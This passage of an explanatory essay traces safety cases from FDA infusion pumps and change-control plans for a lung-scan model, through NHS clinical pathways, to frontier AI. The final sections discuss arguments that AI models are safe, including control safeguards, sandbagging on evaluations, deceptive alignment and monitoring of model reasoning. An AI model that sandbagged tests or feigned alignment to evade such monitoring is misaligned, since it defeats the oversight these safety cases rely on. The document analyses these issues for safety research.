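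FDA did not plan to hire more reviewers for safety cases or to give reviewers more time. Paul Jones, an FDA specialist, taught a class for the industry using slides titled *Thoughts on Assurance Cases* (2011). In one slide, headed "A day in the life of a regulator", the reviewer reflects that "3 more of these are due Monday". Asking for long new documents without adding readers risked the careless reading that the Nimrod's safety case had received. FDA did encourage manufacturers to discuss their safety cases with its staff before submitting them, and asked for an executive summary from those who used their own format.

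### A common template, and what it achieved

FDA staff spent about two years working out standard argument structures, both for their own guidance and for reports by the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), an American standards body. This work led to a technical report for industry, TIR38. The current edition, AAMI's *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), explains in 51 pages how to complete an assurance case report for an infusion pump. According to its catalogue entry, it helps manufacturers comply with "new additional FDA pre-market requirements". FDA had deliberately called them recommendations, but a company that needs its permission to sell a pump may see them as requirements.

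Wassyng, Singh and colleagues proposed going further and using an assurance-case template for each type of product as a standard. They point out that many existing standards describe how a company should develop a device, not what the finished device must achieve. With a template, manufacturers would know in advance what reviewers expect. There would also be the danger Star described, that people mistake a completed form for a safe product. FDA reduces this risk by telling manufacturers to check that any borrowed argument applies to their pump.

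FDA tried the method on 30 submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012. It found that manufacturers got more pumps cleared and withdrew fewer submissions. They took longer to answer the agency's questions, but FDA's review time did not change significantly. FDA reported these results without figures. They suggest that safety cases helped companies get through the review, perhaps because the companies prepared better answers. The results do not cover recalls or injuries, which were the reason for the initiative. Any effect on these would be hard to measure, because FDA also began inspecting every registered pump manufacturer in November 2011, and better manufacturing could reduce recalls by itself.

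Hospital staff have little chance to use the argument in a safety case, because FDA gives it the same confidentiality as the rest of a 510(k) submission and generally cannot release trade secrets from it. A nurse may therefore never learn that the manufacturer is relying on nurses to read a warning.

### Permission to change a model in advance

A pump's safety case describes a particular design, and FDA expects the manufacturer to revise it when the design changes. Machine-learning devices change more often, because a manufacturer may want to retrain the model whenever it has more data. Its lawyers then have to ask whether the new version "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness" of the device. If it could, the manufacturer generally needs to make a new submission. Retraining can easily have such an effect, for example by improving results on average but worsening them for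 some patients.

Repeated submissions are slow. Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, note that approval has sometimes taken more than a year. Repeated submissions also affect a growing industry. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the number of AI devices authorised by the FDA rose from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025.

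FDA floated a solution in 2019, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" together with its device. If FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts:

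- The Description of Modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The Modification Protocol explains how the manufacturer will handle data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes the results that count as a pass.
- The Impact Assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the planned tests will keep the device safe and effective.

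These parts resemble the scope, evidence and argument of a safety case, except that the evidence does not exist yet and FDA instead approves a way of producing it.

The plan also has legal force. FDA considers it one of the device's "technological characteristics". If a manufacturer departs from the plan, its device will generally be legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and FDA can then seek to seize it or stop its sale. FDA reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025, according to National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025).

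### An update to a lung-scan model

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, from a CT scan. Doctors sometimes need a surgical biopsy to distinguish the disease from more than 200 similar ones, and the operation can be fatal. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the second version, which adds a model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

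The plan required the new version to show a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, the same thresholds as the original. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software identifies, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software rules out. The new version also had to be "non-inferior" to the old one, with a margin of 10 percentage points. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

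| Measure | Threshold | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed the non-inferiority test easily. The lower end of each interval had to be above −10, and the actual values were −1.2 and −0.5. The results did not show that version 2 was better, which would have required both intervals to be entirely above zero, and neither was. Version 2 correctly identified 37 of the 83 patients and version 1 identified 34, a difference that could be chance. The change is still acceptable under FDA's guidance, which allows changes that maintain performance as well as those that improve it.

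The fixed thresholds matter more over a series of updates because they limit the total decline in performance. If a manufacturer only compared each version with the one before, performance could fall by a few points each time without the device ever failing the test.

A machine-learning researcher might still worry about reusing the same 300 patients. Testing both versions on the same people makes the comparison more precise, and none of these patients were in the training data. But if a developer tests many candidate models on one group and keeps the one that scores best, that score will overstate the model's performance. A plan that allows repeated updates therefore needs rules about how often the developer can reuse its test data. The overall figures also don't show that both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8% among patients whose lung capacity was still good.

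### A shared working language

The 10-point margin is good evidence that the people using such a plan have developed a simplified common language for their joint work, as the radar physicists and engineers in Galison's account did. A statistician uses the margin as the boundary in a hypothesis test, and a lawyer uses it to help distinguish a permitted update from an unauthorised one. They can agree on whether the software passed without sharing a theory of what makes a device safe.

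FDA also defined terms that the professions used differently. Machine-learning researchers often use "validation" for comparing trained models and adjusting their settings. FDA calls this stage "tuning" instead. Without this definition, a developer could write that a model had "passed validation", meaning that it had done well during development, and a reviewer could think it had met its users' needs. VIPER's buyers may have misunderstood "proof" in a similar way.

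The terms have spread beyond the agency. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a 2026 white paper from a surgeons' society, uses FDA's names for all three parts of a plan. But Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe a plan as having two core components, the list of permitted changes and the protocol for making them, and use the names from FDA's 2019 discussion paper for both. They leave out the impact assessment, which is the part closest to an argument. Kelly's complaint that people who write safety cases neglect the argument seems to apply here too.

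FDA has more power over this language than manufacturers do, since it writes the definitions and can refuse a plan. But manufacturers can negotiate before they submit, and FDA expects to discuss and revise plans during its review. If the two sides cannot agree, FDA may authorise the device without the plan. They talk regularly enough to develop a working language, though few companies may be using it so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found change plans documented for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024. The final guidance came late that year, so use may have grown since.

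Doctors and patients are less involved in the exchange. FDA recommends that manufacturers use labels to tell users about the plan and each update, but manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. A radiologist could learn that Fibresolve had changed without learning how IMVARIA trained the new model, because the full training procedure is proprietary.

FDA is also less involved after authorisation. The manufacturer runs the tests, decides whether the new version has passed and keeps the records. FDA does not intend to review the adequacy of these changes again in the manufacturer's next submission. This resembles the delegation at Boeing, with the important difference that FDA has approved the pass marks beforehand. The pass marks protect patients only against problems that someone thought to measure. As a further safeguard, section 515C requires a rival that uses the device as a predicate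 to compare its product with the version FDA reviewed, not one later changed under the plan.

### Why general-purpose models are harder

Fibresolve is used to answer one question about one kind of scan, and doctors can eventually establish the right answer. In the study, they had surgical tissue from 94.7% of the patients. The developer can therefore define a good result before retraining. A general-purpose model is used for thousands of tasks, many without an agreed right answer, and retraining may change its performance on all of them.

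The legal limits on change plans would also be difficult to apply to general-purpose models. A change must keep the device within its intended use, and FDA thinks even most smaller changes to the stated uses are too hard to judge in advance. It wants plans to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The developer of a general-purpose model often trains a new version to make it more capable, and may discover some of its abilities only afterwards. Users also find uses that the developer never intended. The European Union's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defines in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be.

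A change plan could still cover a narrow part of a general-purpose system. The company that makes model M could specify how it will retrain the filters for biological weapons, and the maximum share of dangerous requests they may let through and of biology students' questions they may block. It could not write a comparable plan for the next version of M, because that model might help with dangerous work outside the list of restricted topics.

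## English and Scottish hospitals: what happened when clinicians wrote safety cases

An infusion pump is one of dozens of devices, computer systems and procedures that a hospital patient may depend on. Between 2011 and 2016, clinicians in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) tried to write safety cases for whole clinical pathways, the routes patients take through their care. One safety case covered prescriptions for patients moving from the emergency department to an admissions unit, and another covered the handover from daytime staff to the out-of-hours team.

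*What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the first documented attempt to apply the method to clinical pathways. The NHS in England has required safety cases from makers of health information technology since 2013 (Sujan and Habli, *Changing the patient safety mindset*, 2023), but software is much closer than a clinical pathway to the products that safety engineers usually assess.

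### Nine sites and 13 safety cases

A team at the University of Warwick developed the programme, Safer Clinical Systems, with money from the Health Foundation, a British charity. Eight hospital sites, seven in England and one in Scotland, took part from 2011 to 2014. Five of them continued into a second phase, which ran until 2016, and one new site joined them. Each site formed a team from several professions. The team had to map its pathway, look for hazards, introduce safeguards and then write a safety case. The first eight teams had training, a manual and advice from experts, but teams had less help in the second phase.

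Each team was supposed to state in its safety case how safe the pathway now was (the "safety claim") and explain how it had made the risks as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP (the "confidence argument"). The documents were meant for the hospital's own executives and board, and no regulator had asked for them.

Liberati and colleagues conducted 128 interviews with team members and programme leaders and 15 with senior hospital leaders. They also observed the teams for more than 850 hours and analysed 13 safety cases. They had expected 14, but one site struggled with the programme and did not produce one. The Health Foundation funded both the programme and this evaluation, though the findings are not flattering to the programme.

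| In the safety cases | Median | Range | Safety cases with a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages, without summary and appendices | 20 | 14–40 | 13 |
| Pages in total | 43 | 14–360 | 13 |
| Hazards or ways the pathway could fail | 22 | 5–99 | 11 |
| "High-risk" hazards | 7.5 | 4–36 | 8 |
| Measures for tracking safety | 5.5 | 3–13 | 12 |

The teams found and rated hazards using engineering methods such as Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, in which people go through a process step by step and ask how each step could go wrong and how much that would matter. They often disagreed about which data to trust. The number of hazards may depend more on how finely a team divided its pathway than on how dangerous the pathway was, so a board could not safely conclude that a pathway with 99 hazards was worse than one with five. The researchers got a count of high-risk hazards from only eight of the 13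 safety cases.

### Good analysis and missing arguments

The teams were much better at describing hazards than at arguing about safety. None could make a clear safety claim and support it with a strong confidence argument, and no site explicitly discussed whether it had reduced the risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Some listed what they had done during the project instead of saying how safe the pathway had become. Others compared the risk from each hazard before and after their changes, without reaching a conclusion about the pathway as a whole. Statistical analysis did not support some of the improvements they claimed.

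Inexperience explains part of this. The clinicians had never written such documents before, and one participant expected the team to need several attempts before it understood what a safety case was. But some teams may also have been unable to claim honestly that their pathway was safe. One team reported that its pathway could fail in 99 ways, was still unacceptably unreliable and needed radical redesign. This is a good account of risk, but it shows the opposite of what a safety case is supposed to show. It is closer to the "risk case" that Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod accident.

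Other teams were less open about the risks that remained. An observer at one meeting noted that staff discussed changes they would like to make but didn't write down the ones they thought impossible. Nobody could have learned about those changes from the finished document.

### What the boards did with bad news

Every team found problems it could not fix. These included staff shortages, incompatible computer systems and delays in discharging patients. Teams often fell back on training and written procedures, which engineers regard as weak safeguards. On this point, Liberati and colleagues cite an earlier study, *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, which examined 42 safeguards planned by teams at four of the hospitals.

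Some clinicians therefore used the safety case to ask senior managers for money and support, hoping that a systematic account of the dangers would persuade them. According to one participant, a team "very bravely went to the board" and said that its own processes were unsafe.

Some leaders welcomed this. One said that a safety case would be easier to respond to than the quality data they normally received, and that an unsafe part of the system would always get priority. Others could not see what a safety case added to the hospital's risk register, its existing list of known risks.

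The most awkward objection was about priorities, because the safety cases described harm that might happen while the same boards were dealing with incidents that had already injured patients. One leader compared this to a council that waits for someone to die before it pays for a pedestrian crossing. Boards are also legally obliged to act on safety risks revealed to them, and several leaders feared that the few pathways with safety cases would attract money that could do more good elsewhere.

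This worry is not only about self-protection, because safety cases can also skew a hospital's priorities. Suppose a safety case identifies a fault likely to harm two patients a year, while a pathway that nobody has analysed harms ten. A board that must respond to what it has in writing will fix the documented fault. Writing a safety case for every pathway would remove this bias, but one leader thought a hospital might then have hundreds of them, and that nobody would read them. Another leader worried about how the media might use such a document. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views were, but the views show that candour could cause problems even when nobody had done anything wrong.

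### A reader who could not refuse

In the industries that developed safety cases, the company that writes one has the money to reduce the risks, and the regulator can refuse permission until the company has reduced them. If the company admits to a hazard, it can also present a solution.

The clinicians who wrote the safety cases had little money or authority, and they sent them to hospital boards, which had more. A board could reject a safety case, but it could hardly stop treating emergency patients until the pathway was safe. It also had no agreed standard for deciding whether a risk was acceptable. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) found that all six British industries they reviewed used some form of ALARP (reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable"), while healthcare had no comparable idea of acceptable risk. A team that listed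 its unresolved dangers therefore could not know whether the board would provide money, do nothing, or regret that the dangers had been written down.

The lack of a regulator is not a complete explanation. Sujan and colleagues point out that Lord Cullen, who led the Piper Alpha inquiry, thought a safety case should primarily assure the operator itself, with regulatory compliance secondary. By that standard, hospital boards were the right readers. Liberati and colleagues suggest that, without a regulator, leaders may have felt less pressure to act, but they do not conclude that adding one would have worked. A regulator could not have supplied the missing staff, for example. The Health Foundation's *Safer Clinical Systems* (2014), a summary of the programme's evaluation, concludes that local teams can achieve only so much unless organisations and the wider health system also act.

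A regulator could make clinicians less candid. Sujan and colleagues think hospitals would need a promise that they would not suffer for setting out their risks. But a regulator that ignored the risks hospitals disclosed would be of little use to patients. It would have to penalise hospitals for doing nothing about a risk but not for disclosing it, and hospital managers would have to trust it to do so.

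### What earlier reviewers expected

The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* (2012), published before most of these results were available, was fairly hopeful about safety cases. The reviewers expected them to encourage clinicians to think about risk in a structured way and to help different disciplines communicate. They also warned that safety cases could become a paper exercise, stop reflecting everyday practice or be written by the wrong people. The comparison by Sujan and colleagues comes from the same research, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence. For that research, experts reviewed the literature on each industry in early 2011, then discussed their findings at a workshop with people from industry and healthcare.

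Sujan and colleagues warned against having the wrong people write safety cases, as when companies hire consultants to write a standard report and learn little about their own risks. The hospital teams avoided this problem. They talked to colleagues about how the work was really done, and one participant called the experience "quite an eye-opener". But they lacked the skills of a safety engineer, and Liberati and colleagues think hospitals would need new specialist posts for this work. People who know where a pathway goes wrong usually can't also construct an argument about it, so they would have to write the safety case with someone who can.

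The Health Foundation's *A proactive approach to safety management* (2013) rightly suggested that clinicians would find safety cases less daunting, because discussing hypothetical failures avoids the blame that can follow real ones. The charity did not foresee that boards could also more easily postpone action on a danger that had not yet hurt anyone.

Mark Sujan, who led the review, suggested in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, that safety cases might let outside assessors judge hospitals on how well they prevented incidents instead of on compliance. By 2016 he and his colleagues were more cautious. They recommended that hospitals use safety cases to explain their current risks, and doubted that using them to prove acceptable safety would work in the short term. Sujan and Habli still favour safety cases for healthcare. Both belonged to the Safer Clinical Systems team, and *Changing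 the patient safety mindset* lists this as a competing interest.

### Do readers understand safety cases?

*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), which Kelly co-wrote, says the main benefit companies get from Goal Structuring Notation is better comprehension. Most evidence for such claims comes from asking practitioners.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine people, including two assessors from an American certifying agency. Seven said the clear structure helped developers and assessors communicate. One assessor said it let the agency tell a manufacturer more precisely what was wrong. Four found the diagrams easy to understand, yet the participants rated finding their way around large safety cases as the most important difficulty. A reader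 can learn half a dozen symbols in a few minutes and still get lost among 500 boxes. Five recommended adding text and tables.

Stålhane and Myklebust interviewed 35 experts from 17 companies and organisations, mostly in Norway and Sweden, for *The many faces of safety cases* (2023). Thirteen of the 17 mentioned better communication. But ten said they needed a safety case to show that they had followed the relevant standards and regulations, and one thought that a safety case proved nothing and only described how the company had worked. Stålhane and Myklebust say that an author who writes to protect the company from blame is like the company's lawyer. A reader who expects an engineer's honest assessment could easily misjudge what such an author writes.

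Some practitioners also worry about showing their doubts to outsiders. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 practitioners, 12 of whom had used "defeaters", explicit reasons why a claim might be false. One company used them to find about 25 problems that its earlier safety cases had missed, and about 12 of these had no easy fix. Even so, some practitioners feared that leaving defeaters in the final version, even resolved ones, would attract unfair criticism from readers who did not know the method. The hospital teams had faced a similar difficulty, since in both settings an author who recorded doubts could look less competent than one who recorded none.

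Thirteen of the 19 also disliked methods that calculate confidence as a number. One reason was that outsiders might trust the number more than was justified, a pattern MacKenzie called the certainty trough. Only six said they had used the results of any confidence assessment, numerical or otherwise, to support a decision to deploy a system.

The interviewees in all three studies were mostly engineers, assessors and other specialists. Asking them whether safety cases help people communicate does not test whether a reader has understood one. People can think they have understood a safety case when they have not, as the managers at the Nimrod handover meetings probably did. The hospital researchers did interview board members and executives, who were not specialists, but they did not test their understanding either.

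Researchers disagree about the format in which readers usually receive safety cases. *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024) says that diagrams are popular with researchers, but companies typically write safety cases as free text. However, of the 19 participants in Diemert and colleagues' study, 17 had used a structured notation and 13 had used ordinary prose. Diemert and colleagues recruited people they knew professionally, so their sample may be unusually familiar with diagrams.

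### How someone could test them

Diemert and colleagues compare their results with five earlier studies of practitioners. All five used interviews or questionnaires, so none was a controlled experiment on whether readers understand an argument better as a diagram or as prose. Researchers could test this fairly simply by hiding the same gap in a diagram and a prose version of an argument, giving each version to a different group of readers, and counting how many in each group found it. The readers could include lawyers and board members as well as engineers.

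It is much harder to find out whether safety cases improve safety. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation based on safety cases works better than regulation without them. They noted that airliners have extremely low accident rates, although their certification does not require safety cases. Habli and colleagues warn that their own field risks "a crisis of legitimacy" unless it produces better evidence.

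Habli and colleagues sketch a study of aircraft software that would compare a diagrammed safety case with a detailed list of hazards and with the free-text documents that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would first check whether engineers better understood how software failures could cause an accident, then count safety incidents caused by software over five years. One hypothesis is that a clearer argument would make little difference for the wheel brakes of an ordinary airliner, but would reduce incidents for a pilotless aircraft that steers itself on the ground. Another is that very formal notation would make matters worse, because people from different professions would find the safety case harder to discuss. Habli and colleagues expect such a study to be expensive and think that observing real projects is more practical.

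They also suggest that safety cases may work by making engineers understand their own systems better. The hospital clinicians' experience supports this, as does an analyst in Cheng and colleagues' study who said that writing down an argument exposed assumptions that had no evidence. If this is the main benefit, the people who write a safety case will gain more from it than those who read it. A board or regulator that reads the finished document gets the writers' conclusions, but not the understanding the writers gained by talking to staff and finding out they had been wrong.

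## How AI researchers adopted the safety case and what safety engineers objected to

The AI researchers who took up safety cases in 2024 adapted the method largely from published work on defence, nuclear power and aviation, whereas the hospital teams had training and expert advice. The researchers' version soon appeared in international reports and company policies. In 2026 a group at the University of York that included a safety engineer and a lawyer objected that AI researchers had adopted the name and diagrams of safety cases without enough of the underlying method.

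### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) published one of the earliest accounts, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*. They sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four types and compare each to a reason to believe that a robber will not steal a diamond.

| Argument | The robber | The AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Is an infant | Could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even without safeguards |
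| Control | Is in jail | Might be able to cause one, but safeguards prevent it |
| Trustworthiness | Does not steal | Could cause one, but reliably behaves as its developer intends |
| Deference | Cannot get past a security firm, according to its chief executive | Is safe in the judgement of AI advisers at least as credible as human experts |

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models improved. They thought inability arguments could be very strong for weak models but would not last, because a model that could do half of the mental work in a large economy would probably have some dangerous abilities.

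They also proposed a six-step procedure based on Failure Modes and Effects Analysis, which the hospital teams had used. A developer describes the whole system and the decision at stake, names the unacceptable outcomes, and justifies its assumptions about where the system will run. It then divides the system into parts, assesses each part, and finally considers what the parts could do together. The last step matters because a developer may run millions of copies of a model, and copies that are harmless alone might cause harm together.

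In October 2024 Buhl and colleagues connected safety cases to the safety frameworks that developers were starting to publish. They argued that a complete safety case has to show that the developer followed its own framework and also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable, including why the capability thresholds are in the right place.

### From research papers to company policies

The British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, announced a research programme on safety cases in August 2024. Its *Safety cases at AISI* adopts the Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case and describes collaborations with two frontier developers and several research groups. The institute's researchers wrote "sketches", which are best guesses at an argument for a particular system, and "templates", which developers can fill in. Hilton, Buhl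 and colleagues (2025) then argued for the method more generally in *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety*.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report* and the *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities, define safety cases by citing the 2024 papers by Clymer's and Buhl's teams. Policymakers who rely on these documents therefore learn about the method from AI researchers rather than from the engineers who developed it.

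Companies were already interested when the institute announced its programme. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of its policy for more capable models, and Google DeepMind listed a "safety case with red team validation" among its safeguards. (A red team is a group that tries to defeat a safeguard.) SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that by September 2025 Google DeepMind required a safety case review for both large internal rollouts and public releases once a model reached certain capability levels. The company still works under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and published version 3.1 in April. Anthropic has begun publishing risk reports.

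Seven months before Google DeepMind's requirement, the institute's researchers had concluded that nobody could yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model. The requirement is compatible with that conclusion if the company means something less demanding by "safety case", such as the best argument available at the time. But a director or regulator who hears that a model "passed its safety case review" needs to know which meaning the company intends.

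### From "no unacceptable risk" to a test score

In *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), Goemans, Buhl and colleagues show how an inability argument might work for cyberattacks. They draw the argument in Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a notation with fewer symbols than Goal Structuring Notation. The main branch runs from a very broad claim to a test score.

| Claim | What must be true for the next claim down to support it |
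|---|---|
| The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Conventional and novel attacks together include every kind of attack |
| It poses no unacceptable risk through conventional attacks | The developer has examined the right attacks, including the easiest harmful ones |
| It cannot raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in attacks on critical national infrastructure | Certain practice tasks are a good guide to real attacks |
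| It stays below the danger threshold on those tasks | The developer has tested the ways in which an attacker would use it |
| In a particular test, it scored no higher than an apprentice would | The testers made no serious errors and drew out the model's full ability |

Goemans and colleagues start with the easiest harmful attacks because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. A technical non-expert might be a data analyst with $1,000 and a few weeks to spend, and an apprentice has one to three years' professional experience. The tasks are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player breaks into a computer system to find a hidden string of characters. The supporting evidence is the evaluation result, with an independent review if possible.

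Goemans's team, which included Buhl, put no number in the top claim because nobody could reliably convert test scores into a probability of disaster. In earlier papers, Clymer's team had suggested, as an example, a limit of 0.1% on the chance of a catastrophe while a model is deployed, and Buhl's team had used one in ten million per year. For a model deployed for one year, the first limit is 10,000 times higher than the second. A regulator looking for the field's view of "safe enough" could have found three different answers in papers published within eight months.

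The riskiest step is probably replacing a claim about real attacks with one about practice tasks. Suppose a beginner solves 10 of 40 tasks, an apprentice solves 20, and the model alone solves 12. A beginner working with the model might still solve 22, more than the apprentice, if each can do things the other cannot. The template therefore allows for trials with people as well as automated tests, although volunteers may be less determined than real attackers.

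A low score could also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. Goemans and colleagues want them to keep improving the prompts and tools, and to train the model further on examples of success, until more effort makes little difference. Even then, a hostile state might have better examples, such as a private database of software flaws. The model might also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models, but anyone using the template now would have to reconsider it.

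They acknowledge that their diagram treats each claim as either true or false. If a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five conditions in the table, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. If any condition is false, the model may still be harmless, but the test result no longer shows that it is.

The template also works only while models do badly on the tests. The most capable models are now too good at hacking for this argument, so their developers have to base their safety cases on safeguards or on the model's trustworthiness.

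### A claim with no argument beneath it

Feakins published the critique *Clear, Compelling Arguments* in March 2026 with Ibrahim Habli, who has worked on safety cases for many years, and Phillip Morgan of York Law School.

One of their objections concerns the template's other branch, which covers attacks unlike any known today. This branch claims that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" and lists three pieces of evidence directly beneath: the developer watches for new kinds of attack, has a procedure for revising the safety case, and can take the model offline in an emergency. The template gives no argument for why this evidence supports the claim.

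The problem here is that the claim is much broader than the evidence. Monitoring and emergency plans show that the developer would try to limit the damage from a new kind of attack, but they don't show that there is no risk. A good safety case can still place evidence directly beneath a claim, as the diagram for model M and Feakins and colleagues' own diagram both do.

The engineers' complaint points to a gap in the reasoning, not just a problem with notation. The missing argument might be that the developer would notice a new attack and stop it before it did unacceptable harm. Writing this argument down lets readers see how to challenge it. Goemans and colleagues themselves list the main challenges, as defeaters. Harm could spread faster than the developer can respond, and the developer may be unable to monitor a model whose weights it has published. Companies also have strong reasons not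 to withdraw a product.

### Safe because of how people built it

Feakins and colleagues object more strongly to how late AI researchers start arguing that a model is safe. In their view, AI researchers mostly wait until a model is finished and then argue that it is safe because they found nothing wrong with it. They say that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and that tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

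This leaves out decisions that affect the risk, such as whether a developer removes material about weapons from the training data or rejects a design that would make the model's reasoning harder to follow. Someone who reads a safety case early can ask for different training data, but someone who first sees it a week before release can do little except approve the model, delay it or ask for more filters.

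The AI researchers had paid some attention to development. Buhl and colleagues mention that developers in some industries start a safety case before they build the system and keep updating it. In the AI Security Institute's 2025 article, they imagine engineers consulting an evolving safety case while deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about robbing banks. The institute also said that a full safety case would cover the developer's safety culture and staff training. Feakins and colleagues know of some of this work but find it thin. They also complain that Hilton's team seems to consider organisational culture relevant only to less capable systems, when powerful and opaque ones may need it most.

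Feakins and colleagues give an example of how the meaning of "safety case" can change as the method spreads. In a 2025 paper on safety testing, Bowen and three co-authors cited a 1997 British defence standard, which they took to mean that a developer needs only one compelling safety case and can then stop testing. Feakins and colleagues reply that defence contractors have to keep reviewing a system until it goes out of service. They suspect that the AI literature may have caused the misunderstanding.

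Some of Feakins and colleagues' other criticisms are weaker. Clymer and colleagues suggested turning parts of safety cases into fixed standards, and they object that this defeats the purpose of goal-based regulation. But British operators already have to name the technical standards they will follow, as Hopkins pointed out, and Feakins and colleagues themselves want industry standards for AI like those for car safety. They also object to Clymer and colleagues' proposal that outside experts write a risk case alongside the developer's safety case. Their reason is that Haddon-Cave meant risk cases to replace safety cases, but that doesn't show that using both would work badly.

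Clymer's and Buhl's teams both recommend safety cases partly because other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues' most general objection is that this experience is irrelevant to AI unless researchers adopt the methods as well as the name. They think researchers who don't adopt the methods should call their work something else.

This is a fair warning against borrowing another industry's reputation. But AI researchers have also borrowed some of the method, including the notations and the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise, so they can claim some of the reputation. Both sides' arguments also need that reputation to be more secure than it is. Habli co-wrote the earlier review that described the evidence for the value of safety cases as poor, so even a faithful copy of the method would have fairly weak support.

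### Hazards and threat models

The two fields also use different words for what can go wrong. Feakins and colleagues take "hazard" and "hazardous event" from the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51. Model M can illustrate how these terms relate to a threat model.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | M has learned how to make a biological weapon |
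| Hazardous event | An event that can cause harm | M gives a user working instructions |
| Threat model | A described route by which a model could contribute to harm | Someone without training follows M's instructions, then makes and releases the weapon |

Feakins and colleagues treat "hazardous event" and "threat model" as analogous, but in practice the two fields consider different harms. Clymer and colleagues are concerned with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Safety engineers include any physical or environmental harm, and increasingly some psychological harm. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, could worsen many people's mental health without causing a catastrophe in Clymer's sense.

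The York group asks what this means for goal misspecification, where the goal a developer gives a system fails to capture what the developer wants. They ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only when it could kill thousands of people, or only when the model is superintelligent and scheming, and who decides. Suppose a badly specified goal leads an AI medical assistant to give advice that injures 50 people a year. An engineer would certainly put this in the hazard log, but an author looking for catastrophes could leave it out.

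Threat models are also common in computer security, where they usually involve an attacker. Goemans and colleagues use another term, "risk model", for a combination of an attacker, a method and a target. Someone who works through a list of attackers could easily miss a filter that stops working during maintenance, and an engineer who lists faulty parts could just as easily miss a clever attacker. Traditionally, different specialists have written safety cases and security cases as separate documents, but a frontier model needs both kinds of analysis. A regulator who reads that a developer has "addressed all identified threat models" should therefore ask whether anyone looked for ordinary accidents.

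Engineers define risk by combining the probability of a harm with its severity, often by multiplying them. Feakins and colleagues point out that if human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible probability of it produces an infinite risk. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite risk, so under ALARP a developer could never justify omitting a further precaution. To avoid this, a regulator would first have to give extinction a finite severity or set a separate limit on its probability.

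### The engineers' alternative

Feakins and colleagues draw their own argument in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top claim is that the model does not lead to a catastrophic impact in a stated setting, such as a transport network or a public online service. They divide this claim between two hazardous events. One is the model giving users material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. For each event, they argue that the developer has sufficient controls in place during development, at deployment and afterwards.

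| Hazardous event | Example of a control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons material | Filter the training data | X% fewer harmful outputs than earlier models |
| Weapons material | Give the model written rules that help it resist attempts to get round its safeguards | More than X hours of manual attack before one succeeds |
| Weapons material | Check who users are | Records showing that unverified users have limited access |
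| Deceptive alignment | Train the model so that its stated reasoning better reflects how it reached its answer | X% improvement in faithfulness |
| Deceptive alignment | Examine the model's internal workings | Signs in under X% of examples that the model recognised a test |
| Deceptive alignment | Monitor the model's reasoning after release | X% accuracy compared with human checks |

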